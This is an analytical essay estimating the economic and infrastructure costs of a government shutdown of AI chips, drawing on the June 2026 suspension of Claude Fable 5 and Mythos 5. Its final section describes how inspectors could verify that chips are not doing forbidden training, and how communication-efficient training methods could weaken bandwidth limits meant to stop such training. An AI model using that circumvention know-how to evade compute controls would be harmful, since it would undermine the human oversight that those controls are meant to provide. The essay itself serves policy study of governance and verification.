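Rental prices vary widely, even for the same chip. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* reports that an H100 rents for $2 to $12 an hour, with a median near $3.39 by one count. Amazon sells prepaid blocks of time at $5.97 per H100, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026). Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives November medians of $1.60 for a group of older chips that includes the H100 and $5.45 for the newest chips. The newest data-centre chips do somewhat more than twice the work of an H100, so $5.45 is about $2.40 for an H100's worth of computing.

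Posted prices also exclude the private contracts of the largest buyers, who probably pay less. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI's estimates of its capacity imply that it used the equivalent of about 900,000 H100s on average that year, so it paid roughly $2 per H100 per hour. The $2.50 used to illustrate Lieu's bill is therefore a reasonable price for the world's chips as a whole.

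At that price, 31 million H100s would earn about $1.9 billion a day:

| | One day | Thirty days |
|---|---|---|
| Rental value of all AI chips at $2.50 an hour | $1.9 billion | $56 billion |
| The same at $1.60 an hour | $1.2 billion | $36 billion |
| The same at $3.39 an hour | $2.5 billion | $76 billion |
| OpenAI's revenue | $137 million | $4.1 billion |
| Anthropic's revenue, at its rate in May | $123 million | $3.7 billion |

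Epoch AI's usual margin of error on chip numbers is a factor of about 1.5 either way, which widens the range for the daily figure to between $0.8 billion and $3.8 billion. The central estimate is about 0.6% of the world's daily economic output. Turning the chips off would save their owners only about $65 million a day in electricity. This assumes a price of eight cents per kilowatt-hour and 1.1 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing, which is what OpenAI's data centres needed at the end of 2025.

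OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Anthropic's was approaching $45 billion in May, according to Epoch AI, and has probably grown since. The two companies count revenue differently. Anthropic includes the full value of sales through partners, and Axios later reported that a $70 billion figure for OpenAI that circulated in September had done the same. At $70 billion a year, OpenAI would lose about $192 million a day if AI chips stopped.

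Together the two companies earn about $260 million a day, a seventh of the $1.9 billion daily rental value of the world's chips. Most of the gap is because they were using only 15% to 20% of the running chips at the end of 2025. That share of the rental value is between $280 million and $370 million a day, fairly close to what they earn.

Most of the other chips belong to businesses whose AI revenue nobody reports separately. Meta, for example, owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and used roughly half of it to choose which posts and advertisements to show users. It took in about $200 billion that year, or $550 million a day, nearly all from advertising. If its chips stopped, it could fall back on simpler methods, such as showing the newest posts first, and would keep some of that revenue, though it is unclear how much. A loss of even a quarter would equal OpenAI's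 entire revenue.

Who bears the loss would depend on contracts. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), nearly equal to its annualized revenue. If it had to keep paying during a thirty-day stop, it would spend about $4.1 billion on idle chips. If its contracts excused it from paying, the cloud companies would lose about that much instead. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year, or $41 million a day, to rent chips from Elon Musk's xAI. Counting this money as both Anthropic's revenue and xAI's rental income would overstate the total loss.

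### How much of the compute serves customers

Banning only some uses of AI chips would preserve the value of the uses still allowed. If inference continued and training stopped, the amount preserved would depend on how much chip time goes to each.

The best evidence comes from OpenAI. Epoch AI found from reported figures that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025, after using more for research and development in 2024. Heffernan forecasts in *The 2030 Compute Landscape* that inference will take about two-thirds of the whole industry's AI compute in 2026. That is consistent with OpenAI's shift toward inference, but OpenAI had only 10% to 15% of the running chips at the end of 2025, and no one has published measured shares for the rest.

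If inference accounts for half to two-thirds of the $1.9 billion daily rental value, a rule that allowed only inference would preserve between $0.9 billion and $1.2 billion of it. The rule would also preserve nearly all of the revenue and the present benefit to users, because both come from finished models. The rental figures therefore understate how valuable the rule would be in the first weeks. Over several years the lost training would matter more, for the reasons in the previous section.

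A narrower ban would idle fewer chips. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and other research rather than to the final training runs that produced its released models. If that was still true in 2025, a rule that stopped only the final runs would have idled less than a quarter of the company's chips. The MIRI draft would stop more than that, because many experiments at a company like OpenAI would also exceed the draft's thresholds.

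Developers also use inference internally, running their own models to write code and help with experiments. According to Epoch AI, the value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently been doubling about once a month. If a ban allowed inference for customers but not for AI research, the share of compute that could keep running would be smaller than the inference share, and the gap might grow.

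The loss would depend on which chips were shut down as well as how many. Epoch AI measures how many long requests from AI agents a chip can handle at once, which depends on memory and connections as well as raw speed. By that measure, the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while peak arithmetic speed grew 2.6-fold. Nvidia's Blackwell chips provide about 73% of the capacity but only half of the arithmetic speed. A government could therefore, in principle, shut down half of the world's compute and keep nearly three-quarters of the capacity to run AI agents by leaving only the Blackwell chips on. The real share may differ, since a test with one large model on a recent Blackwell chip reached only about half of the calculated throughput. Blackwell chips are also among the best for training, so they are the ones an inspector would most want switched off.

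### What adoption figures can show about a sudden stop

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. These figures show how many firms a shutdown could affect directly, but not how badly. A bakery that drafts its advertisements with a chatbot counts the same as a company that sells automated customer service. The figures also leave out firms that use no AI themselves but depend on a supplier that does.

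Frequency of use is more informative. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% said they used it every day. Daily users would notice a one-day stop, while someone who uses AI a few times a year might not notice one that lasted thirty days.

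These numbers allow a rough estimate of the benefit to users at work. The United States has about 160 million workers, so 16% is about 26 million people. If losing AI cost each of them an hour a day, and an hour of work is worth about $45, the loss would be about $1.2 billion per working day. The hour is a guess, but it has some support. In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., 2026), 637 American and British scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But scientists use AI more than most people do, nearly half of them daily, and people often misjudge how long a task would have taken without it.

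An hour saved may also produce less than an hour's worth of output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). If other work followed the same pattern, only about a sixth of the extra activity would reach customers, and the estimate for American workers would fall from $1.2 billion a day to about $200 million. Over thirty days, about 21 of them working days, the estimate ranges from $4 billion to $24 billion.

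The result also gives some idea of what programmers would lose in a stop. If losing AI exactly reversed the gains, coding activity would fall by as much as 64% and releases by about 23%. But the study measured the effect of gaining AI, and losing it suddenly could be worse. A team that used AI to write twice as much code would have to maintain all of it without AI, and newer staff may never have learned to do the job by hand. On the other hand, a team with finished code waiting for review could keep releasing software for a while.

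Scientists could draw on a similar reserve of untested hypotheses. About 41% of those in the study by Codreanu and colleagues said their backlog had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. A laboratory with a year's supply of ideas to test loses little if it can't generate new ones for a month, provided it can run the tests without AI. The survey did not ask about a stop, so this is an inference from where the delays now occur.

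In McKinsey's survey for *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 37% of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, the same as before. This suggests that most companies would not lose much profit straight away if AI chips stopped. It is weaker evidence about the loss to society, because competition can pass the benefits of AI on to customers as lower prices. A company whose profits have not risen could still lose money if it had rebuilt its work around AI and no longer had the staff or software to go back.

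These surveys provide little data on the heaviest users, who may account for a large share of the value. Some of Apple's software engineers can reportedly use up to $300 worth of AI a day, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). That is a limit, not an average, but an employer is unlikely to allow it without expecting at least as much in return. The surveys also omit people who use AI outside work, often for free. OpenAI alone serves around a billion people, so every ten cents of daily benefit per person adds about $100 million a day.

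All these estimates will become outdated quickly. In April 2026, 4% of new mathematics papers on a major preprint site acknowledged using AI; in August, 25% did, according to Epoch AI. Postponing a shutdown by a year would probably make it considerably more expensive.

### How the loss changes with the length of the stop

A one-day stop would cost less than a day's worth of AI services, because people can postpone much of the work. A student can ask a question the next day, and a company that processes invoices overnight can do two nights' worth the next night. Most monthly subscribers would keep paying. But tasks that lose their value within minutes or hours can't be postponed, especially those in essential services such as hospitals.

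Work postponed during a shutdown can be made up later only if there is spare computing capacity. If the chips are normally busy half the time, they can clear a day's backlog in one day. If they are busy 90% of the time, it takes nine days, and the backlog from a thirty-day shutdown would take nine months. Developers have recently had little spare capacity. In May, Epoch AI found that demand for AI output seemed to be growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to supply it grew 3.4-fold, though it called its estimates of demand highly uncertain. If that continued, customers would abandon much of the postponed work or pay more for it.

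The price of renting AI chips rises sharply in a shortage. H100 rents rose 40% when demand for AI agents grew rapidly, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, and the investor Tunguz reported that rents for the newer B200 chip rose from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in six weeks. This matters most if only some countries shut down their chips, since a worldwide shutdown would leave none to rent. Companies in the countries that shut down would try to rent chips elsewhere, and everyone would pay more, including people in countries that had not shut anything down.

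After a few weeks, people would find other ways to work, such as writing their own code, hiring temporary staff, going back to older software or running small models on ordinary computers. Doing without AI chips may be easier than the capabilities of the best models suggest. In November, Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, including two of the strongest available, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (*Our latest work*). Employers with similar experiences will have kept people who can do the work themselves, at least for now.

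Some made-up numbers show how these effects combine. Suppose AI services are worth $1 billion a day, and look at how much of that value people could recover:

| Length of stop | Made up later | Replaced by other methods | Total loss | Loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 70% | 0% | $0.3 billion | $300 million |
| Thirty days | 20% | 15% | $19.5 billion | $650 million |
| One year | 5% | 50% | $164 billion | $450 million |

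On these assumptions, the thirty-day stop costs 65 times as much as the one-day stop, not 30 times. After that, the loss per day falls as people adapt. Multiplying a daily figure by the number of days therefore tends to give a total that is too high or too low.

The table leaves out debt, which would make a long stop worse. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the big cloud companies' capital spending was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter of 2026, so they have to borrow or draw on savings to keep building. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have other businesses and could survive some months without income from their AI chips. A smaller company that had borrowed to buy chips and had nothing else to rent out could miss loan payments within a few months. Its lenders might then seize chips that nobody was allowed to use, and become warier of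 lending to the rest of the industry.

Companies would also stop ordering new equipment. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that AI-related investment contributed about one percentage point to American economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025, almost 40% of the total. That estimate counts only the increase in investment. Worldwide spending on AI equipment and data centres is now approaching $1 trillion a year, equal to about 3% of American GDP. If most of it ended, builders and chip makers would lose their orders long before anyone had measured the effect on users. Money and workers would eventually move to other industries, but workers such as data-centre electricians would not find equivalent work immediately.

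Chips lose value even when they are off, because better ones keep appearing. A typical leading chip is used to train the largest models until about 3.9 years after its release, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, so a one-year shutdown would use up about a quarter of that time. Adding this loss to the rental value would count it twice, because owners already set rents to cover the ageing of their chips. Rental prices don't include the loss of staff, however. If engineers leave an idle company for other jobs, service will be slow or unreliable after the power returns.

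A short emergency stop could therefore cost well under $2 billion a day if essential services had backups, while a stop of several months might do much of its damage through debt and cancelled investment. That longer-term damage depends on how long people expect the shutdown to last. Most companies could arrange to wait if governments announced a shutdown of exactly sixty days and lenders believed them. But if no one knew when it would end, lenders might refuse to wait, even if it turned out to last only sixty days.

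### What would settle the size of the loss

Cloud companies and developers already have some of the missing numbers. They could report how many chip-hours go to outside customers, to their own use of AI, to experiments and to final training runs, and how busy the chips are at each hour of the day. These reports would replace the range of half to two-thirds with a measurement and show how quickly the chips could clear a backlog.

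The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 created a natural experiment. It took two Anthropic models out of service worldwide, and customers had to switch to another model, work by hand or wait. Anthropic and its competitors could work out from their records how many customers did each, and their larger customers could report what happened to their output. This evidence would show only the cost of a system-level stop, because other models were still available.

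Outages of AI services would also help researchers estimate the loss. If one developer's service fails for six hours, a researcher can compare its customers with similar companies that use a competitor, and follow both groups for some weeks to see how much of the lost work the first group makes up. But outages rarely last long enough for researchers to infer anything about a thirty-day stop.

To measure the effect of longer stops, companies could take AI away from randomly chosen teams for a day, a week or a month. They would need to count finished products, sales or solved problems, because Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a wide gap between activity and releases. Economists could offer private users different sums of money to give up AI for a month and see who accepts. Someone who refuses $30 but accepts $50 values a month of access at between those two amounts.

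Even good experiments of this kind would probably underestimate the cost of a full shutdown. A team that loses AI for a month can get help from colleagues who still have it, and its suppliers and customers carry on as usual. If everyone lost AI on the same day, no colleagues would still have it, and many companies would be looking for the same temporary staff.

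## How far essential services depend on AI compute

Estimates of lost income miss some of the harm a shutdown would do to people waiting for an ambulance, a bank payment or running water. A shutdown could disrupt these services in three ways. A hospital might lose an AI model it uses directly, for example to write up doctors' notes. A police force that uses no AI might rent ordinary servers in a building that also houses AI chips, and lose them if the authorities closed the building. And the electricity grid might become unstable when some of its largest customers suddenly stop drawing power, which would affect everyone who relies on it.

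A service can use AI without depending on it. The sooner its essential work would fail without AI, the more it depends on it. A hospital without AI would run late but go on treating patients, as long as doctors can type their own notes. If an ambulance service had replaced its call handlers with AI and kept nobody who could take over, people could die within the first hour of a shutdown.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

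The closest thing to a test came in June 2026. On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to cut off foreign nationals' access, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company disabled both models for everyone, without notice to customers. It did so because the order took effect immediately, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

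Many of them switched to another model. GitHub (2026) removed Fable 5 from its coding assistant, Copilot, the same day and kept the other Claude models, including Opus 4.8. Cosmic, which sells software for managing websites, moved its customers' AI agents to Opus 4.8. When Fable 5 returned, Cosmic kept the agents on Opus 4.8 unless customers chose to switch back, because the older model did most jobs well, according to the company's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*.

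Some companies may not have known that they were using the suspended models. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to look for sales platforms, internal tools and customer systems that called the models under another name or adopted the newest model automatically. A hospital that buys its software could easily have the same problem, since the supplier chooses the model.

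On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day, after nearly nineteen days offline.

Nobody seems to have published a measured loss from the suspension. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that the government could do something similar again, but Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) gives no figure for June. The company's revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter, which included almost all of the suspension, to $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Revenue was already growing so fast that the cost of the suspension can't be worked out from these totals.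 FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) left its central forecast of Anthropic's annualized revenue for May 2027 unchanged at $93 billion, partly because Anthropic's coding product ran on models that the order did not affect. The forecast does not include customers' losses.

The suspension is decent evidence about withdrawing one new model but poor evidence about a full shutdown. Fable 5 had been public for three days, so hardly anyone could have reorganised a hospital ward or a payment system around it. Customers could go back to the model they had used the week before, or switch to a competitor's. A full shutdown would remove Opus 4.8 and the competitors' models at the same time. Even in June, the choice among the most advanced models was limited, because the government also asked OpenAI to restrict its newest model, GPT-5.6, to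 vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

The US defence department's experience is more relevant to services that have used AI for longer. The department fell out with Anthropic early in 2026 over military uses of Claude and decided to stop using the company's models. In mid-June, about three months after its secretary said he had thrown Anthropic out, the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows elsewhere (Fortune, 2026). Up to a third may still have been waiting to move, even though the department wanted to leave and had other suppliers. One reason switching can be slow, according to Greenberg Traurig, is that a company may have to test the new model, or check it against customers' contracts and industry rules, before it can move the work.

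This dependence is likely to grow. Anthropic says the IT company DXC plans to build Claude into systems that banks and airlines rely on. The harm from a shutdown also depends on how long it lasts. In a hypothetical example from Mondaq, an accountancy firm uses an AI agent to register new clients and run the legal checks on them. The firm could manage without the agent for a few days, but losing it for weeks or months could be disastrous.

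### Shared buildings and cloud services

A service that uses no AI could still fail if a shutdown also stopped ordinary servers. An outage in October 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, gives some idea of how far such a failure can spread. It began just before midnight Pacific time on October 19 in the company's Northern Virginia region, a group of data centres that work together. Two copies of a program that updates internet addresses interfered with each other and left the address of a database service blank, so other AWS services that needed the database could no longer find it, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia*.

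The Pragmatic Engineer reports that thousands of websites and apps failed or slowed down, including the messaging service Signal. At call centres that used Amazon's telephone software, callers heard busy tones or silence, and some staff could not sign in. For about an hour and a half, some customers around the world could not log in to an AWS data-analysis service because it checked their identity through Virginia.

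AWS restored the missing address in a little over two and a half hours, but needed nearly twelve more to get most services working normally. The system that manages its servers had such a large backlog that new attempts timed out before it could finish them. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers had to work out a fix during the outage. After a long shutdown, a cloud company would have to restart far more at once, and essential services might stay down long after the power came back.

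During the AWS fault, the buildings kept their power and virtual servers that were already running stayed up. An order to unplug a whole building would stop those servers too. But cloud companies spread important services over several buildings so that the services can survive the loss of one. Closing one mixed building might do less damage than the AWS fault, while closing every building in the region would do much more. Unplugging only the AI chips would avoid most of this harm, provided that none of the cloud company's own control software needed them, which outsiders have little way to know.

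Disabling a small share of the world's computers can disrupt essential services. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that disabled 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*). The failure disrupted airlines, banks, hospitals, police departments and emergency call centres (Nadeau, *Recent CrowdStrike outage*). AI chips are also a small share of the world's computing equipment, but that doesn't guarantee that essential services could do without them.

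CrowdStrike's update broke the computers people worked on, though, and an AI shutdown would leave those running. A nurse could still open a patient's record unless it was stored on a server in a closed building. Both failures were also accidents, whereas officials who order a shutdown can choose the time, warn people, and leave the machines that matter on if they know which ones those are.

### When data centres leave the grid together

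Grid operators have to keep electricity supply equal to demand from second to second. They have long planned for the sudden loss of a power station, but much less for the sudden loss of a large group of customers. Losing many customers at once makes the grid's frequency and voltage rise, which can damage equipment or cause further failures.

PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, had its largest event of this kind on July 22, 2026. At 7:56 a.m. a mechanical failure knocked out a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia, and data centres switched to backup power, removing 2,970 megawatts of demand from the grid. This raised the voltage, which led other data centres to disconnect another 1,099 megawatts. PJM's total load fell by about 3,800 megawatts, or nearly 4%. Operators reduced power station output and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, compared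 with the 30 that the standards allow. PJM reports no significant effect on reliability.

Two similar events in the same area, in July 2024 and February 2025, had each involved about 1,500 megawatts. *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025) counts about 60 separate data centre loads in the 2024 event, the largest of which lost 85 megawatts, so it did not require any giant sites. The loads disconnected together because their protective equipment reacted to the same disturbance. An order for many medium-sized sites to shut down at noon could have the same effect.

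The loss of demand could also be larger. At 1.1 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing, the chips sold by mid-2026 would draw about 34 gigawatts worldwide. If a fifth of that were on one grid of PJM's size, switching it all off at once would remove nearly 7 gigawatts of demand, almost twice the loss in July. If the shutdown were spread over four hours, demand would fall by less than 30 megawatts a minute, and power stations could reduce their output to match.

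The computers in these events mostly kept working on backup power. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at AWS, describes such a switch to backup power as a clean success from inside the building. If officials ordered a shutdown and managed it well, it would disturb the grid little, but users would lose service completely. If they cut only the grid supply, without warning, they would disrupt the grid while the chips kept computing on backup power.

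Reconnecting data centres to the grid also needs care. In 2024, about 1,260 megawatts of demand stayed off the grid for hours, largely because many data centres count voltage dips and, typically after three in a minute, stay on backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. The *Incident Review* from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability rules for the continent's grid, warns that large loads could cause new problems if they return without control. If a government shut down AI chips over a false alarm, it would have to bring them back in stages.

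Grid companies are not fully prepared to manage this. In May 2026 NERC found that they generally lacked adequate procedures for data centres and similar loads. In *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), NERC asked grid operators to set up direct communication with these sites and agree on joint procedures, but it cannot penalise companies that ignore the request. According to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), these drops happen within seconds and leave operators almost no time to respond. Federal regulators have ordered NERC to submit the first binding rules by December 31. Rules on how data centres must ride through a disturbance should follow in 2027.

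The grid is still the least worrying of the three links, at least for a planned shutdown. Operators handled a 3,800-megawatt drop in demand with no warning, and could handle far more with a few hours' notice. Once they had adjusted, more electricity would be available for everyone else.

### Cyber defence

Cyber defence is the hardest case, because a shutdown could take AI away from defenders but not from attackers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The attackers were combining automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones.

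Defenders use AI to find flaws in software before attackers do. According to the security company Aviatrix, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations an early version of Mythos for this purpose in April, and by June it had added around 150 more, including operators of power, water and health services. Aviatrix says the organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

When Anthropic suspended the models in June, more than a hundred executives from technology and security companies asked the government to relent. They wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said the restriction would give defenders less time to prepare before attackers made full use of such models.

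It is unclear how much protection defenders lost when the models were suspended. In Anthropic's own tests, older and weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and China's Kimi K2.7, found all the flaws listed in the report that had prompted the order. Defenders therefore had good substitutes for finding flaws of that kind, though so did attackers. But Anthropic also describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, so defenders probably lost some ability to find the difficult ones. Nobody seems to have identified a break-in that the suspended models would have prevented.

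The balance would vary with the kind of stop:

| Measure | What defenders lose | What attackers keep |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of one model | That model | Open models and rival services |
| Full shutdown in one country | Nearly all AI run in that country | AI run abroad |
| Full shutdown worldwide | Nearly all AI | Hidden chips and small models on ordinary computers |
| Ban on large training runs | Future models | Existing models |

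A shutdown in only one country looks like the worst kind for that country's cyber defenders. They might rent chips abroad, but a bank or a power company may not be allowed to send its code to a foreign data centre, while criminals would ignore such rules. Attackers also have good tools. As the June suspension ended, a Chinese model matched a leading American one on important cybersecurity tests, according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic's top models are back*. A worldwide shutdown would be fairer to defenders, although attackers who kept a few hidden chips would then face defenders who had none.

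After a shutdown, defenders would still know about the security flaws AI had already found. In May, large banks were passing on what Mythos had found to smaller banks without access to it. Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank said that lack of access was no excuse for inaction, according to the World Economic Forum (2026). Banks could still repair known flaws by hand with the chips off, and organisations that already had a long list of unrepaired flaws would lose little at first if they couldn't add to it. They would lose more if they also relied on AI to write the repairs or spot intruders. The British agency thought that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen, so a short shutdown need not leave a careful organisation defenceless.

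### Reducing the harm

The most useful measure is to keep AI chips in their own buildings, as Scher and Thiergart recommend. The AWS outage suggests that cloud companies would also have to make sure that login systems, address records and other control software could run without the AI sites.

Governments could exempt named services. The return of Mythos 5 to selected organisations on June 26 was such an exemption, but it came two weeks after the order, which would be far too late for an emergency room. Officials would need a list beforehand that shows, for each service, which model its software uses, where that model runs and what else the software needs. The AI Kill Switch Act would have officials consider critical infrastructure when they write their rules, and that would be a good time to make the list.

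Exemptions also weaken the shutdown. If governments exempted 1% of the world's chips, the equivalent of about 310,000 H100s would keep running. Together in one cluster, at 40% of their rated speed, they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about nine days. Governments would therefore have to keep the exempt chips in small, scattered groups or inspect them closely. Cyber defence is especially awkward to exempt, because a model that is good at finding flaws can help attackers as well as defenders.

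Even an hour's notice would let a hospital print its medication lists and call in more staff. Under a planned agreement, governments could give months of notice. In an emergency, notice might give a dangerous system or the people running it time to copy the model elsewhere, so officials might have to warn grid operators and hospitals privately, or give no warning. A gradual reduction carries a similar risk, but it lets operators drop the least urgent work first. AWS did something similar during its recovery, delaying background tasks so that requests needing an immediate answer could go through.

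Backup models work well when only one model fails. When Claude Fable 5 had a fault for four and a half hours in July, Copilot users could avoid it by switching to another model, according to GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026). In a full shutdown of AI compute, the backup would have to be a small model on ordinary processors, older software or a person, and the service would have to give that person regular practice at the task.

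Small organisations are likely to be the least ready for a shutdown of AI compute. Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper, says that large companies can afford a range of models while smaller ones tend to rely on the same few. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, 79% said their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. Organisations that have never practised stopping an agent probably haven't practised working without AI agents either.

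Rehearsals would reveal faults that plans on paper miss. During the AWS outage, the company's customer support system moved to another region as designed, but a different program then supplied bad account data, and the system locked out legitimate customers.

### What nobody has counted

No public list shows which essential services would fail without AI, or how soon. Regulators could ask hospitals, banks, utilities and emergency services whether each important task uses AI, how long it can wait, and who or what would do it instead. They should check the answers with drills, since managers may not know whether their suppliers' software uses AI. A hospital could switch off its AI tools for one shift, with staff ready to restore them, and record which tasks slowed down and which stopped.

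The data on buildings may arrive sooner. NERC has asked grid planners to find out what each large computing site is for, including how much of its load is AI training, inference or ordinary computing. Emergency officials could use the answers to identify sites they could close without stopping other services. But NERC is collecting the answers to plan the grid, and some details may be confidential, so governments would have to arrange access for the officials who might order a shutdown.

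## Whether forbidden training can be told apart from permitted work

If governments leave some AI chips on, whether for hospitals or for everyone who uses existing models, they need proof that those chips are not training forbidden models. This is much harder than checking that chips are off, because answering a doctor's question and training a forbidden model both consist of multiplying and adding numbers.

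Scher and Thiergart describe two ways for an operator to show that it is not carrying out a large training run. It can show that its chips are incapable of one, because of how it has connected them or how the manufacturer designed them. Or it can account for so many of the chips' working hours that a forbidden run would not fit into the rest. In November 2024 they estimated how long the main checks would take to develop:

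| Check | What inspectors need access to | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Slow links between pods | Cables and networking equipment | Less than two years |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Full records of the work, including code, inside a data centre that both sides trust | One to five years, and up to six for the data centre |
| Comparing power and network readings with a baseline | The code for a short time, then only the readings | Less than two years |
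| Secure processors attached to chips | The design and manufacture of the processors | One to three years for existing chips, two to five for new ones |
| Chips built only for inference | The design and manufacture of the chips | One to four years, plus mass production |

These figures are estimates of how long the work would take once somebody started it in earnest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the research organisation RAND, warned that many of the technologies had not yet been built or stress-tested. Researchers have since tested a few of them, mostly by measuring electricity and often on a single chip.

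### Slow links between pods

To train a large model, developers divide the data among many groups of chips. Each group holds a copy of the model, works through its share of the data and calculates how every weight should change. Before the next step, the groups exchange and average these changes so that their copies stay the same. Each exchange is about as large as the model. A group that only answers questions sends and receives text, which takes up very little space. A network link can therefore be fast enough for answering questions but far too slow for training.

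Suppose a model has 10^12 parameters (weights) and each change takes 2 bytes. Every pod must then send 2 terabytes in a full exchange. If the pod's only outside link carries 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) per second, that takes 16,000 seconds, or nearly four and a half hours. A training run with 100,000 exchanges would take about 50 years. Now suppose the same pod runs the finished model and handles 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. At 4 bytes per token, it needs 400 kilobytes per second, about 0.3% of the link's capacity.

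The example assumes that each pod holds a whole copy of the model and has no other link. It also assumes that the pods exchange all the changes after every step without compressing them, and that they can send and receive at the same time.

Scher and Thiergart did a similar calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mostly in pods of 128 H100s. To keep up with training, each pod would have to send and receive about 131 gigabytes per second. To run the finished model, a pod of that size needs only about 85 kilobytes per second, roughly 1.5 million times less.

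Inspectors could check the links without seeing any code. The operator would install networking equipment with a physical switch between a slow and a fast setting, and inspectors would watch it with cameras and visit at random. They would also have to check that nobody had hidden a radio in the pod, perhaps by enclosing it in a metal cage that blocks the signals. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the best options if governments need a method soon, because it requires only small changes to existing equipment.

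However, slow links between pods do not prevent training inside a pod. At 40% of their rated speed, 128 H100s would need about 62 years for a run of 10^26 FLOP, but only seven and a half months for 10^24 and about 23 days for 10^23. Newer chips would take less than half as long. Limiting pods to this size would therefore prevent a frontier training run, but not every run that the MIRI draft forbids.

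### Training methods that communicate less

With newer training methods, each pod can train alone for many steps before sharing its changes, and can compress them before sending. Scher and Thiergart estimate from experiments published by 2024 that pods could exchange changes about a hundred times less often and that each exchange could be about a hundred times smaller, which together would reduce communication by a factor of about 10,000.

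For the model with 10^12 parameters, a run that would normally take 100,000 exchanges would spend this long on communication:

| Method | Link of 1 gigabit per second | Link of 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| Full exchange after every step | 51 years | 51,000 years |
| A hundred times fewer exchanges | 6 months | 510 years |
| Fewer exchanges, each a hundred times smaller | 2 days | 5 years |

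A gigabit link would stop the older methods but would hardly slow a developer who could make both savings work. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest a limit of 1 megabit per second in their Llama example, which would make training take about a hundred times as long as over fast links, even with both savings. They also considered a developer that splits the model itself across pods, with each pod holding a few layers and passing its results to the next. In their example, such a run would go at about one two-thousandth of the speed of Llama's training because of the slow links.

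The stricter limit restricts permitted users more. At 4 bytes per token, sending 100,000 tokens a second takes 3.2 megabits per second, which exceeds the limit, so the operator would have to compress the text. Scher and Thiergart think compression could probably get below one bit per token, reducing the total to about 0.1 megabits per second. Images are a bigger problem because a 1-megabyte picture takes eight seconds to send. A pod of 128 chips could therefore deliver only seven or eight a minute, and video would be practically impossible. Loading the Llama model into a pod would take about 75 days. Operators would need to switch to the fast setting perhaps once every 48 hours, and inspectors would have to supervise its use.

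Scher and Thiergart suggest that most pods could be limited to text, with inspectors watching the few that produce images or video more closely. Alternatively, governments might restrict only a pod's output to text, so that a model could process an X-ray but would have to describe it in words. Either rule would preserve most chatbots and coding tools, but companies that sell AI video would lose much of their capacity.

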